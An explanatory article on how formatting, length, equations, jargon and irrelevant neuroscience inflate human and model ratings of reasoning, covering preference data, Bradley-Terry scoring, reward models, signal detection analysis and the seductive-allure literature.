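# Formatting, equations and tables as confounds in human judgments of model reasoning

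## What it means for presentation to confound a judgment of reasoning

People score language models' answers or pick the better of two, and developers use many thousands of these judgments to rank models and train new ones. When an answer contains reasoning, such as a calculation or a proof, the judgment should reflect how good that reasoning is. But the answer's length, headings, equations and technical language may also influence it. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have both studied how much these features affect judgments regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

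Take a school problem. A car drives 60 km to a town at 30 km/h and comes back by the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed over the round trip? Here is a wrong solution as a plain paragraph:

> The two legs are the same length, so they count equally. The average speed is halfway between 30 and 60, which is 45 km/h.

And here is the same solution in steps, with a table and an equation:

1. List the two legs of the trip.

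| Leg | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Outward | 60 km | 30 km/h |
| Return | 60 km | 60 km/h |

2. The legs are the same length, so they count equally: v = (30 + 60) / 2 = 45.
3. The average speed is 45 km/h.

Both versions make the same mistake at the same step. The car spends two hours on the way out and one hour on the way back, so it covers 120 km in three hours and averages 40 km/h. If a rater gives the paragraph 3 out of 10 and the second version 6, the three extra points can't measure the reasoning, because the claims and the mistake are the same. They might measure how easy the answer is to read, how much work seems to have gone into it, or the rater's hunch that anyone who writes out an equation has probably checked it.

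*Presentation* means how an answer looks and is worded, including its length, layout, equations, tables and technical vocabulary. *Substance* means whether the claims are true and the steps support the conclusion. The two are not always easy to separate. For example, adding a time column to the table above would put the entries "2 h" and "1 h" right next to the mistake, but it would also add a new claim, so the table would no longer be the same argument in a different format.

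Researchers who try to vary only the presentation can also change the content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives sample pairs of answers about the benefits of exercise. In one pair, the same three benefits appear as a sentence and as a numbered list, so almost nothing but the layout changes. But in the pair meant to illustrate length, the longer answer also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. A rater who prefers the longer answer may be responding to its length or to the added information.

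A *confound* is a feature that moves a rating and varies along with the quality being measured, so that its effect is mistaken for quality. Both halves of that matter. With the two car solutions, the substance is fixed and the effect of the layout is in plain view. Ordinary ratings don't come in matched pairs like this. If the models that reason better also happen to write longer answers with more tables, then a pile of votes for those models mixes the two, and nobody can read off from the totals how much credit belongs to which. (Presentation can also be a real sign of quality, or help a reader find an error, and a fair analysis has to leave room for that.)

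Whether presentation is a confound also depends on what the rating is for. If a developer wants to know which answer people enjoy reading, a clear layout is part of what the rating should measure. Layout becomes a confound when the developer uses the same rating as evidence about the reasoning.

### How a rater's verdict gets into a model

The usual data are *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, collects them on a large scale. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a visitor types any question, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its designers chose comparisons over absolute scores because they saw no good way to get so many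 strangers to apply the same grading standard.

To turn votes into a ranking, they use the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952. Each model gets a score *s*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If two scores are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning a vote. A gap of 1 gives the higher scorer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score changes none of these chances. In practice, a computer estimates the scores from the recorded votes by looking for the ones that make those votes most probable.

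Suppose two models reason equally well, but one of them uses tables and wins 60% of the time because of it. The fitted gap is then about 0.41, exactly what it would be if that model won 60% of the time by reasoning better. The votes carry no reasons, so the scores can't separate them. (Style control, a correction that adds presentation features to the Bradley–Terry regression, tries to estimate the models' scores with those features held equal.)

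The same formula is also used in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions by training it on example questions and answers. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a *reward model*, typically a copy of the language model modified to output a single number for any answer. Finally, the language model generates many answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them without human review, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

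The reward model learns from a penalty on each pair, the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability it gives to the answer that the rater chose:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) ]

If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the penalty is 0.69. If it puts the chosen answer ahead by 2, the penalty drops to 0.13, and if it puts the chosen answer behind by 2, the penalty is 2.13. Training lowers the average penalty using any feature of the text that helps. If the presence of a table helps predict which answer people chose, then giving points for tables lowers the penalty, and nothing in the formula discourages it. More generally, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reward stands for whatever aspects of the response the annotator was using. The textbook also warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data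 may teach a preference about format and little about subtle truthfulness.

Preference labels omit much of the rater's judgment. Lambert points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen, and both answers may be wrong. Many projects ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but usually keep only the direction. A slight preference for a tidier layout and a strong preference for the only valid proof can therefore produce the same kind of record. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that labelers make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

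When a computer can check the answer, developers can avoid some of this problem. In mathematics, they can build preference pairs with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response, or they can drop preferences and reward the model when its final answer passes the check. Developers now use both methods alongside training from human feedback. But checking the final answer reveals little about the steps that led to it, and many requests have no answer key.

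Some raters are *automated judges*, language models asked to rate or compare answers in place of people. Lambert estimates that one preference costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model, which explains the appeal of automated judges. A well-known judging prompt that he reproduces includes instructions to consider "depth, creativity, and level of detail" and, a few lines later, not to let length affect the verdict. Probably no judge, human or machine, could fully obey both. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while data from models have little noise and more bias. Averaging over many comparisons cancels out noise but not a consistent preference for one kind of layout.

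Bharadwaj and colleagues use "preference models" to mean both reward models and automated judges, since both stand in for human preference. A bias toward certain presentation can therefore enter twice, first when a reward model guides training and again when a judge evaluates the result. If both have the same bias, the evaluation will show improvement even if the reasoning is no better.

### Satisfaction, preference, acceptance and discrimination

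Studies of presentation measure at least four different things, and writers often slide from one to another.

Satisfaction is how good an explanation seems to its reader, usually rated on a numerical scale. The reader can rate it without comparing it to another explanation or deciding whether it is true. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, a psychology article, distinguishes the objectively right explanation from the one people find satisfying, and the same caution applies to ratings of "quality" or "helpfulness". Similarly, *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of AI answers based on retrieved documents, notes that someone may find a well-structured summary useful for a quick overview but not trust it for an important decision.

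A preference vote compares two answers, so a rater can strongly prefer one while believing neither. Someone who knows that the car averages 40 km/h might reject both answers but still vote for the one with the table because its mistake is easier to find. Preference votes can be used to measure how well a rater spots errors, but only if someone else has established which answers are correct.

The *acceptance rate* is the share of answers a person judges correct in a yes-or-no decision. It must be calculated separately for correct and incorrect answers, because a high rate is good for correct answers but harmful for incorrect ones. A single pooled rate doesn't distinguish between the two, and a study that shows people only one kind of answer can't measure both rates.

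*Discrimination* is how well a person tells correct answers from incorrect ones, apart from how readily they accept answers in general. It is usually what people want to know about a reviewer of AI reasoning, and it takes the most work to measure because the researcher needs both correct and incorrect answers, plus a reliable answer key.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, designed a study that meets these demands. Each participant judged eight AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, four correct and four incorrect. One measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They note that this doesn't measure discrimination either, because a person who rejects nearly every answer can score very well on false trust and still be useless as a judge.

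### A worked example

Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate acceptance from discrimination. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies it to news and gives two reasons someone might believe a false statement: they are poor at telling true from false, or they tend to call things true. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive advice from an AI. They count following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm.

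Suppose a rater sees 200 plain answers, half of them correct, and accepts 70 of the correct ones and 40 of the incorrect ones. The rater then sees 200 answers of equal substance with steps, equations and tables, and accepts 85 of the correct ones and 60 of the incorrect ones. Has the formatting helped?

The theory assumes that each answer leaves the rater with an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the rater accepts whatever clears a certain bar. Impressions of correct answers follow a bell curve, and impressions of incorrect answers follow another of the same width, centered lower. The distance between the two centers, in standard deviations, is the measure of discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"). To find it, convert each acceptance rate to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, and subtract:

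d′ = z(acceptance rate for correct answers) − z(acceptance rate for incorrect answers)

For the plain answers, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is about 0.78. For the formatted answers, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.60) is 0.25, and d′ is about 0.78 again. The rater is no better and no worse at telling right from wrong. What changed is the general willingness to accept, which the theory calls the criterion and computes as

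c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate for correct answers) + z(acceptance rate for incorrect answers)]

A negative c means a lean toward accepting. Here it goes from −0.14 to −0.64.

| Answers | Correct, accepted | Incorrect, accepted | d′ | c | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 36% |
| Formatted | 85 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.78 | −0.64 | 41% |

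So the rater accepts 20 more wrong answers and 15 more right ones. Researchers who tested only correct answers would have reported that formatting helps people recognize good reasoning. If they had measured only false trust, they would have found a rise from 36% to 41% and might have concluded that the rater's judgment had got worse. The share of correct verdicts falls from 65% to 62.5%. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues, about tests of AI agents, that a single accuracy figure can't distinguish a failure to recognize the right response from a reluctance or eagerness to give it.

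The acceptance rates don't show why the rater accepts more answers with tables. Tables might make people less strict, or they might make every answer, good or bad, look better by the same half a standard deviation. These two psychological effects might call for different remedies, but either would produce the same acceptance rates.

Being readier to say "yes" is also not always a mistake. If 900 of 1,000 answers were correct, the same change would raise the share of right verdicts from 69% to 80.5% without any gain in discrimination, because "yes" would usually be right. It would also raise the number of wrong answers accepted from 40 to 60. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well people work with AI, therefore defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient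 for the stakes.

Formatting that helped the rater see errors would instead raise d′. For example, if acceptance of correct answers rose to 85 while acceptance of incorrect ones stayed at 40, d′ would rise to 1.29. Something like the time column in the car table might have this effect.

If the two bell curves differ in width, a change in the criterion can look like a change in d′. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z-score, so analysts commonly add one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of answers before dividing. Estimates of d′ are also noisy. With 100 answers in each group and independent judgments, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two values of d′ is roughly 0.5 either way. An experiment that produced these numbers therefore could not rule out a sizable gain or loss in discrimination. Halving the margin would take about four times as many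 answers.

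## Irrelevant neuroscience in psychological explanations

Well before anyone rated chatbots, psychologists held an argument fixed, added material that contributed nothing to it, and checked whether people's ratings changed. In the best-known version, published in 2008 as *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience. Psychologists still call the result the seductive allure effect.

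Weisberg's team took 18 established findings from psychology and wrote two explanations for each. The good one gave a reason for the finding, usually the one the original researchers had given. The bad one was circular and only restated the finding. Each explanation came with or without a remark about the brain that was irrelevant to the logic. Participants rated how satisfying they found the explanations, from −3 to +3.

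One item was about the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know it too, when the true figure is 50%. These are the four explanations, slightly condensed:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The curse happens because people have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who may not know the fact. They project their own knowledge onto others. | Brain scans suggest that the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. People have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who may not know the fact, and project their own knowledge onto others. |
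| Circular | The curse happens because people make more mistakes when judging what others know. They judge their own knowledge much better. | Brain scans suggest that the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes when judging what others know. They judge their own knowledge much better. |

The good explanation is that people misjudge others' knowledge because they have trouble setting aside their own. The circular one repeats that people misjudge others' knowledge, without giving a cause. The brain sentence adds only a location. All thinking happens somewhere in the brain, so the location doesn't explain why people make this mistake.

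Three groups rated the explanations: 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three preferred good explanations to circular ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations, but not experts'. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when the neuroscience was added.

Taking a neuroscience class did not protect students from this effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, point out that the students were more attracted to the neuroscience than the novices were, though there were only 22 students. The expert group was also small. Each of the 48 experts saw only explanations with neuroscience or only explanations without it, so the comparison is between two halves of the group and could easily have missed a modest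 effect.

### Replications with cleaner wording

*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) points out that readers of these materials might have missed the circularity because of the sentence structure rather than the neuroscience. In the plain circular version, the restatement comes right after "because", where it is easy to catch. In the neuroscience version, the brain circuitry comes after "because" and the restatement gets its own sentence, where it can pass for a further detail.

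So they moved the neuroscience to a separate sentence at the end and left the explanation unchanged. They also told their 91 students that the findings were solid and only the explanations were in question. On a seven-point scale, good explanations scored 0.70 points higher than circular ones. Adding the irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by 0.88 points, about equally for good and circular explanations.

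That last detail matters for discrimination. If neuroscience lifts only the circular explanations, as it did for the 2008 novices, the gap between good and bad narrows and readers get worse at telling them apart. If it lifts both equally, the gap stays the same and readers just become more generous, like the rater in the worked example whose d′ stayed the same. (Satisfaction ratings aren't yes-or-no verdicts, so the parallel is loose.)

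Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in each of the two studies in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. The first study grew out of a lecture on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each read one of the four versions of the curse-of-knowledge item and rated it from −2 to +2. Good explanations averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while circular ones averaged −0.04 and 0.07, respectively.

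These students resembled the 2008 experts more than the novices. Adding neuroscience barely raised the circular explanation's rating and lowered the good one's by more than half a point. The gap between them shrank from 0.87 to 0.21, so an irrelevant sentence can make good and circular explanations harder to tell apart even when it barely improves the rating of the circular one. However, this result comes from a single item, and Väth and colleagues fitted no statistical model to the classroom data. Individual classes varied a lot, and the overall pattern settled only after about 400 students had taken part.

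The second study ran online, used all 18 items, and put the neuroscience in its own sentence. Väth and colleagues hoped for 1,000 participants but got usable ratings from only 430. Each person saw up to four items, one for each combination of good or circular explanation, with or without neuroscience. On the scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, a small difference given that the circular ones explain nothing. Neuroscience did not clearly raise ratings of circular explanations more than ratings of good ones.

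The neuroscience raised ratings less among participants with more expertise, which they reported on a six-step scale from no high school diploma to a postdoc or professorship in neuroscience or a related field. In the final model, adding the neuroscience sentence roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating from someone with a high school diploma, as did replacing a circular restatement with a real explanation. The effect of the neuroscience falls to zero somewhere between a science degree and a neuroscience PhD, and beyond that point the sentence lowers ratings. These figures assume that each step on the scale has the same effect. The scale also mixes general education with training in neuroscience, so the figures can't show which of the two makes people less susceptible.

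However, expertise didn't clearly make people better at separating good explanations from circular ones. Even some of the senior academics gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3. The choice of item affected ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did, so an experiment with only a few items could give a misleading result in either direction.

### Pictures of brains

In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) tested the effect of pictures. They had 156 students read three short, made-up news articles about brain imaging, each containing a bad inference. One article reported that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television improves math skills. Each article came with a brain image, a bar graph or no picture, and students rated from 1 to 4 whether the scientific reasoning made sense.

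Ratings of the reasoning were highest with the brain image, and no higher with the bar graph than with plain text. Both kinds of picture made the same text seem better written. In a second experiment, with 128 students, ratings were slightly higher with the brain image than with a colorful map of brain activity that didn't look much like a brain. The reported test statistic (t = 1.85) passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test. In a third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", and rated whether they agreed that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. They agreed more when the article had a brain image. McCabe and Castel report effect sizes of 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 for the three experiments, which they describe as small to medium.

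Other writers were less cautious, and the idea that brain images overwhelm people's judgment spread through education, law and medicine. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on the finding but had trouble reproducing it. They repeated the original study's third experiment, which had shown the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people recruited online, at universities and schools, and from the general public. When they pooled their results with the original data, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26.

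To check whether the public had become warier of neuroscience since 2008, Michael and colleagues also ran five replications of the experiment with neuroscience text, using only circular explanations and 797 people. The effect replicated. Across these replications and the original experiment, the neuroscience text raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the picture.

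The two experiments aren't exact counterparts, because everyone in the picture experiment had already read an article full of neuroscience. The text may have produced whatever effect neuroscience has on readers, leaving little for the picture to add. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' results fit this. Adding a brain image to an explanation that already had a neuroscience sentence raised its rating by a negligible 0.05 points.

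Martha Farah and Cayce Hook disputed McCabe and Castel's claim that the brain images and bar graphs in the original picture experiments carried the same information. The bar graph for the television article showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe, while the brain image also showed that the activity was in similar places for both tasks. Since the article's argument depended on television and arithmetic using the same part of the brain, the image gave readers more evidence for it, and a higher rating could have been reasonable. Farah and Hook seem right about the overlap, but even complete overlap would not show that watching television improves math ability.

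Farah and Hook also noted that people cited the 2008 text study as proof of the power of brain images, although its participants saw none. They suspected the idea had escaped scrutiny because it sounded so plausible. *Critiquing a Classic*, a Discover blog post about the text study, had already warned about "the allure of that which confirms what we already thought we knew". In their own three experiments with 988 people, Farah and Hook found no effect of brain images on judgments of reasoning. As Munoz reported for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Hook concluded that neuroscience might well have special persuasive power, but not necessarily because of the images.

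Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found no bias from brain images in four experiments but did find one in a fifth, where people could compare a brain image with other graphics of the same kind of data. The image had a moderate effect, about half a standard deviation, on people who had already seen another version, and no effect on people who saw the brain image first. Baker, Ware and colleagues (2017), in *Making Sense of Research on the Neuroimage Bias*, describe a literature in which early studies found the bias, a second wave failed to find it, and newer work finds it under certain circumstances.

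### The average effect and its spread

Bennett and McLaughlin pooled this research in a meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 observations. They included only laypeople, but accepted neuroscience presented as either text or pictures, and outcomes measured by either ratings or mock jury verdicts. Where an experiment had both good and circular explanations, they averaged over the two. Their result therefore measures how much neuroscience raises ratings in general, not how well people distinguish good explanations from circular ones.

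They measured the effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the average rating with neuroscience and the average without it, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a slight correction for small samples. The average *g* was 0.25. If the two sets of ratings follow bell curves that far apart, a randomly chosen rating with neuroscience will be higher than a randomly chosen one without it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

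The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.31, so the average is almost certainly above zero. But that interval is about the average only. Someone planning a new experiment needs the *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting should fall 95% of the time. It runs from −0.22 to 0.72. The formula shows why it is so much wider:

prediction interval ≈ g ± 2 × √(τ² + SE²)

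SE is the uncertainty in the average. It is about 0.03 here and shrinks as experiments accumulate. The other term, τ, is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings. It must be about 0.23 to give an interval this wide, and it doesn't shrink with more data because it reflects real differences between settings. If true effects follow a bell curve, about one new setting in seven would have no effect or a reversed one, and another one in seven would have an effect above 0.5.

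So a researcher who studies new readers, topics or questions can't assume the 0.25 still applies. The interval covers only neuroscience added to material for laypeople. Estimating the effect of a table or an equation in a chatbot's answer requires experiments on tables and equations.

Eight of the 60 experiments were outliers. Without them the average falls to 0.20 and the prediction interval narrows to between 0.00 and 0.40, but Bennett and McLaughlin had no reason, before seeing the results, to exclude them. There are also signs of publication bias. Small experiments with null results are scarcer than expected, and only one of the four unpublished studies that Bennett and McLaughlin knew of had found a significant effect. They suggest this is partly because most of the smallest experiments measured satisfaction or perceived quality, where the effect may really be larger. They thought of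 that explanation only after seeing the data, and the true average may well be somewhat below 0.25.

### When people compare two explanations

After excluding outliers from their meta-analysis, Bennett and McLaughlin found an average effect of 0.28 in experiments where each person saw material both with and without neuroscience, and 0.18 where each person saw only one kind. They had predicted this difference, which makes sense if neuroscience impresses people mainly by contrast with an explanation that lacks it. A person voting on two chatbot answers always has something to compare each answer with, so if technical material works in a similar way there, votes should show a larger effect than ratings of single answers would.

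The effect also depends on what people are asked. In experiments where each person saw one kind of material, it was 0.28 for satisfaction, perceived quality and the feeling of understanding, but 0.09 for being convinced. A preference vote is closer to a satisfaction rating, because people can vote without believing either answer.

This second comparison is weaker. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed the pattern after looking at the data, and 11 of the 18 results on convincingness come from McCabe and Castel's original experiment with the BBC article about lie detection and its ten replications. Those all tested a picture, so part of the gap between 0.28 and 0.09 may be due to the difference between text and pictures. Better evidence comes from a 2014 experiment in which Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah asked the same readers several questions about one mock news article. Irrelevant neuroscience text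 made readers feel that they understood much more (an effect of 0.94), but it didn't make the article more convincing or make readers better at finding the flaw in the research.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins ran the experiment that most resembles a preference vote. They showed 255 undergraduates and paid online workers a good explanation and a circular one side by side and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. People who answered at random would have picked the good explanation a third of the time.

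| Which explanation contained neuroscience | Good explanation chosen |
|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

Adding neuroscience to both explanations did not make people worse at choosing the good one. When only the circular explanation had it, they chose the good one barely half the time. Undergraduates accounted for most of this drop. Online workers did not do significantly worse when only the circular explanation had neuroscience than when neither did. For anyone collecting preference pairs, the results suggest that technical padding distorts judgments most when only one response has it.

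Participants also wrote a sentence or two about each choice. Where neuroscience was present, 58% of these comments mentioned the brain or used one of the neuroscience terms. In 84% of the comments that mentioned the brain, participants counted it in an explanation's favor. One person found an explanation "more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff", though an online worker called it mumbo jumbo.

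Weisberg and colleagues did not test a good explanation with neuroscience against a circular one without it, the reverse of their third condition. In that comparison, the neuroscience might well have helped the better explanation and made people look like better judges than they were. Real preference data contain some pairs in which irrelevant material accompanies the better answer and others in which it accompanies the worse one, in proportions that nobody controls.

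## Why technical wording makes weak explanations satisfying

Adding a sentence about frontal lobe circuitry makes an explanation longer and harder to follow, brings in a more basic science, and makes the writer sound like an expert. Psychologists have proposed each of these changes as the reason people find the explanation more satisfying, and the proposals differ on which explanations technical wording should help.

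### Length

If people prefer explanations with irrelevant neuroscience only because they are longer, the preference should disappear when the plain explanations are equally long. Weisberg and colleagues tested this with four of the original 18 items. They lengthened the plain explanations with empty psychological wording to match the neuroscience versions, and also shortened the neuroscience versions to match the plain ones.

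On the scale from −3 to +3, long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Empty padding therefore raised ratings about as much as neuroscience did. The two effects were independent, and neuroscience still raised ratings when length was equal. Both effects were small compared with the gap between good explanations (0.58) and circular ones (−0.13). Only women preferred the longer explanations, and Weisberg and colleagues could not explain why.

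Not all padding works, though. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had added irrelevant social psychology to explanations, and ratings didn't rise.

Weisberg and colleagues also tested whether the technical terms mattered. Some participants read about "brain scans" in plain language, and others read about "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe". Both groups gave higher ratings than people who read no neuroscience, but the technical terms did not raise ratings any further than the plain language did. This result counts against theories that attribute the whole effect to technical vocabulary.

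### Reference to a more basic science

Perhaps people like any explanation that refers to smaller parts or more fundamental processes. Chemistry should then improve explanations in biology just as neuroscience improves them in psychology. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, ordered six fields from social science down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. They wrote explanations that either stayed within one field or included an irrelevant remark from the next one down, with nearly equal lengths. (For physics, the remark referred to smaller particles or more fundamental forces.)

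The 259 participants rated explanations with the remark 1.26 on average and those without it 1.04, again on a scale from −3 to +3. When each field was tested separately, the preference was clear only for psychology and marginal for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. It reversed for social science, where participants gave lower ratings to explanations that mentioned psychology.

One item shows how hard it is to write a remark that adds no information. Male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but they also bob faster when another male is nearby. The good explanation for the faster bobbing is that it is a sign of aggression toward rivals. The bad one is that the males are looking for mates, and bobbing is common in the mating season. Hopkins and colleagues added the same remark to both, that aggressive behavior is associated with higher testosterone. Experts agreed that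 the remark explained nothing, but it introduces aggression, the right answer, into a bad explanation that doesn't otherwise mention it. Readers who preferred the bad explanation with the remark may have been responding to this relevant information.

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* avoids this problem because its 82 participants chose research methods instead of rating explanations. They mostly chose methods from the phenomenon's own field or the next more basic one, rather than always choosing methods from physics.

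Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce the rating experiment's effect in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, despite using similar and sometimes identical materials. Their three experiments were preregistered, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting data. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failure, from a student project. That result is weaker evidence, because the students also found no clear preference for good explanations over bad ones (p = 0.062). In the original experiment, that preference was more than five times as large as the one for basic science, so the student project probably had little chance of detecting the smaller effect.

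Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, argue that people who like circular explanations may not be making a mistake. For example, the claim that vocal cords change pitch by modulating the frequency of vibrations in the air is circular, because pitch is the frequency of those vibrations. But a reader can learn from it that the question is about vibration, and start looking for something in the throat that could speed up or slow down the vibration.

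Meyer and Keil had 260 people rate on a 100-point scale how much insight such sentences gave them. Circular sentences at the level of physics scored about 12 points higher than circular sentences that only reworded the question. Sentences with a real mechanism (muscles stretch or shorten the cords) scored about 20 points higher. In a second study, people who found a circular sentence insightful also tended to think it narrowed down the possible mechanisms (r = 0.50).

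People who said they already knew the physics gave ratings as high as everyone else's, which suggests that technical wording doesn't only impress people who don't understand it. But only 32 of the 178 ratings came from these people, and they reported their knowledge after reading the sentence. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, studied explanations that just apply a label, such as "alcohol causes cancer because it is a carcinogen". People in Russia and Chile found these more satisfying than open repetition, whether or not they could pick out the label's definition. This test was also limited, because it could have detected only a large effect of knowing the definition.

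### Jargon and the crushed candy

Earlier findings on jargon seemed contradictory. Some psychologists had found that it makes explanations more satisfying, and others that it makes them harder to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, noticed that the two groups had used different kinds of explanations, asked different questions and inserted the jargon differently. They varied all three in nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people in total.

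One of their items asked why some candy gives off light when crushed. The plain circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Another version added jargon to this, so that charged leptons collide and the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. In a third, jargon replaced the plain words at about the same length: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". (Leptons are a family of particles that includes the electron, and all visible light consists of electromagnetic waves.)

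Cruz and Lombrozo wrote complete explanations, which gave the steps of a mechanism, and minimal ones, which gave only part of it. One complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges, and the energy is absorbed and then released as visible light. The researchers tested each kind on about 730 people, who rated from 1 to 7 how satisfying and comprehensible the explanations were.

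| Explanation | Satisfaction, plain version | Change with jargon added | Change with jargon as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |

Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made only circular explanations more satisfying. Adding it to minimal or complete explanations hardly changed satisfaction, and substituting it for plain words lowered satisfaction. Jargon also reduced comprehensibility by about half a point to a full point, except when it was added to circular explanations, where it made no clear difference.

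A circular explanation with added jargon scored about 3.5, still below a plain minimal one. But adding jargon to both the circular and the complete explanation shrank the gap between them from 1.6 points to 0.8. By this measure, readers are worse at telling empty explanations from full ones when both contain jargon. These figures come from separate experiments, but Cruz and Lombrozo got nearly the same result when they repeated the comparison within a single experiment with 1,014 people.

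### How jargon fills a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers can tell when a circular explanation in plain language is missing something. When a technical term appears where the missing part should be, readers assume the term supplies it, even if they have no idea what the term means. A complete explanation has no missing part, so jargon only makes it harder to read.

To test this, Cruz and Lombrozo asked people how many gaps each explanation had. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, with a smaller effect on complete ones. The researchers then used *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of jargon's effect on satisfaction passed through perceived gaps. One regression estimates how much jargon changes perceived gaps. Another estimates how much satisfaction changes with each point of perceived gaps, holding jargon constant. Multiplying the two estimates gives the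 indirect effect, and the rest of jargon's effect on satisfaction is the direct effect.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a later experiment, in which 1,012 people read explanations laid out as social media posts. Jargon lowered perceived gaps by 0.44 points, and each extra point of gaps went with 0.65 points less satisfaction:

indirect effect = (−0.44) × (−0.65) ≈ 0.29

The direct effect of jargon was zero, give or take 0.18, so perceived gaps could account for its whole effect. In the 1,014-person experiment, perceived gaps accounted for only part of it. For circular explanations, the indirect effect through perceived gaps was 0.48 and the direct effect was 0.37.

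Mediation analysis can't prove that seeing fewer gaps causes satisfaction. People answered both questions about the same text within moments of each other, and someone with a good overall impression of it might rate it low on gaps and high on satisfaction. The analysis would then show a strong indirect effect even if nobody had thought about gaps until asked.

The jargon might also have taught readers something, since "charged leptons collide" at least hints that electrons are involved. So Cruz and Lombrozo scrambled the letters of the technical terms into nonexistent words, turning "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" into "dryholysis and egenacidosis". For the social media posts, they invented entirely new words, such as "bensatonicity". Circular explanations with invented jargon still satisfied people more than plain ones.

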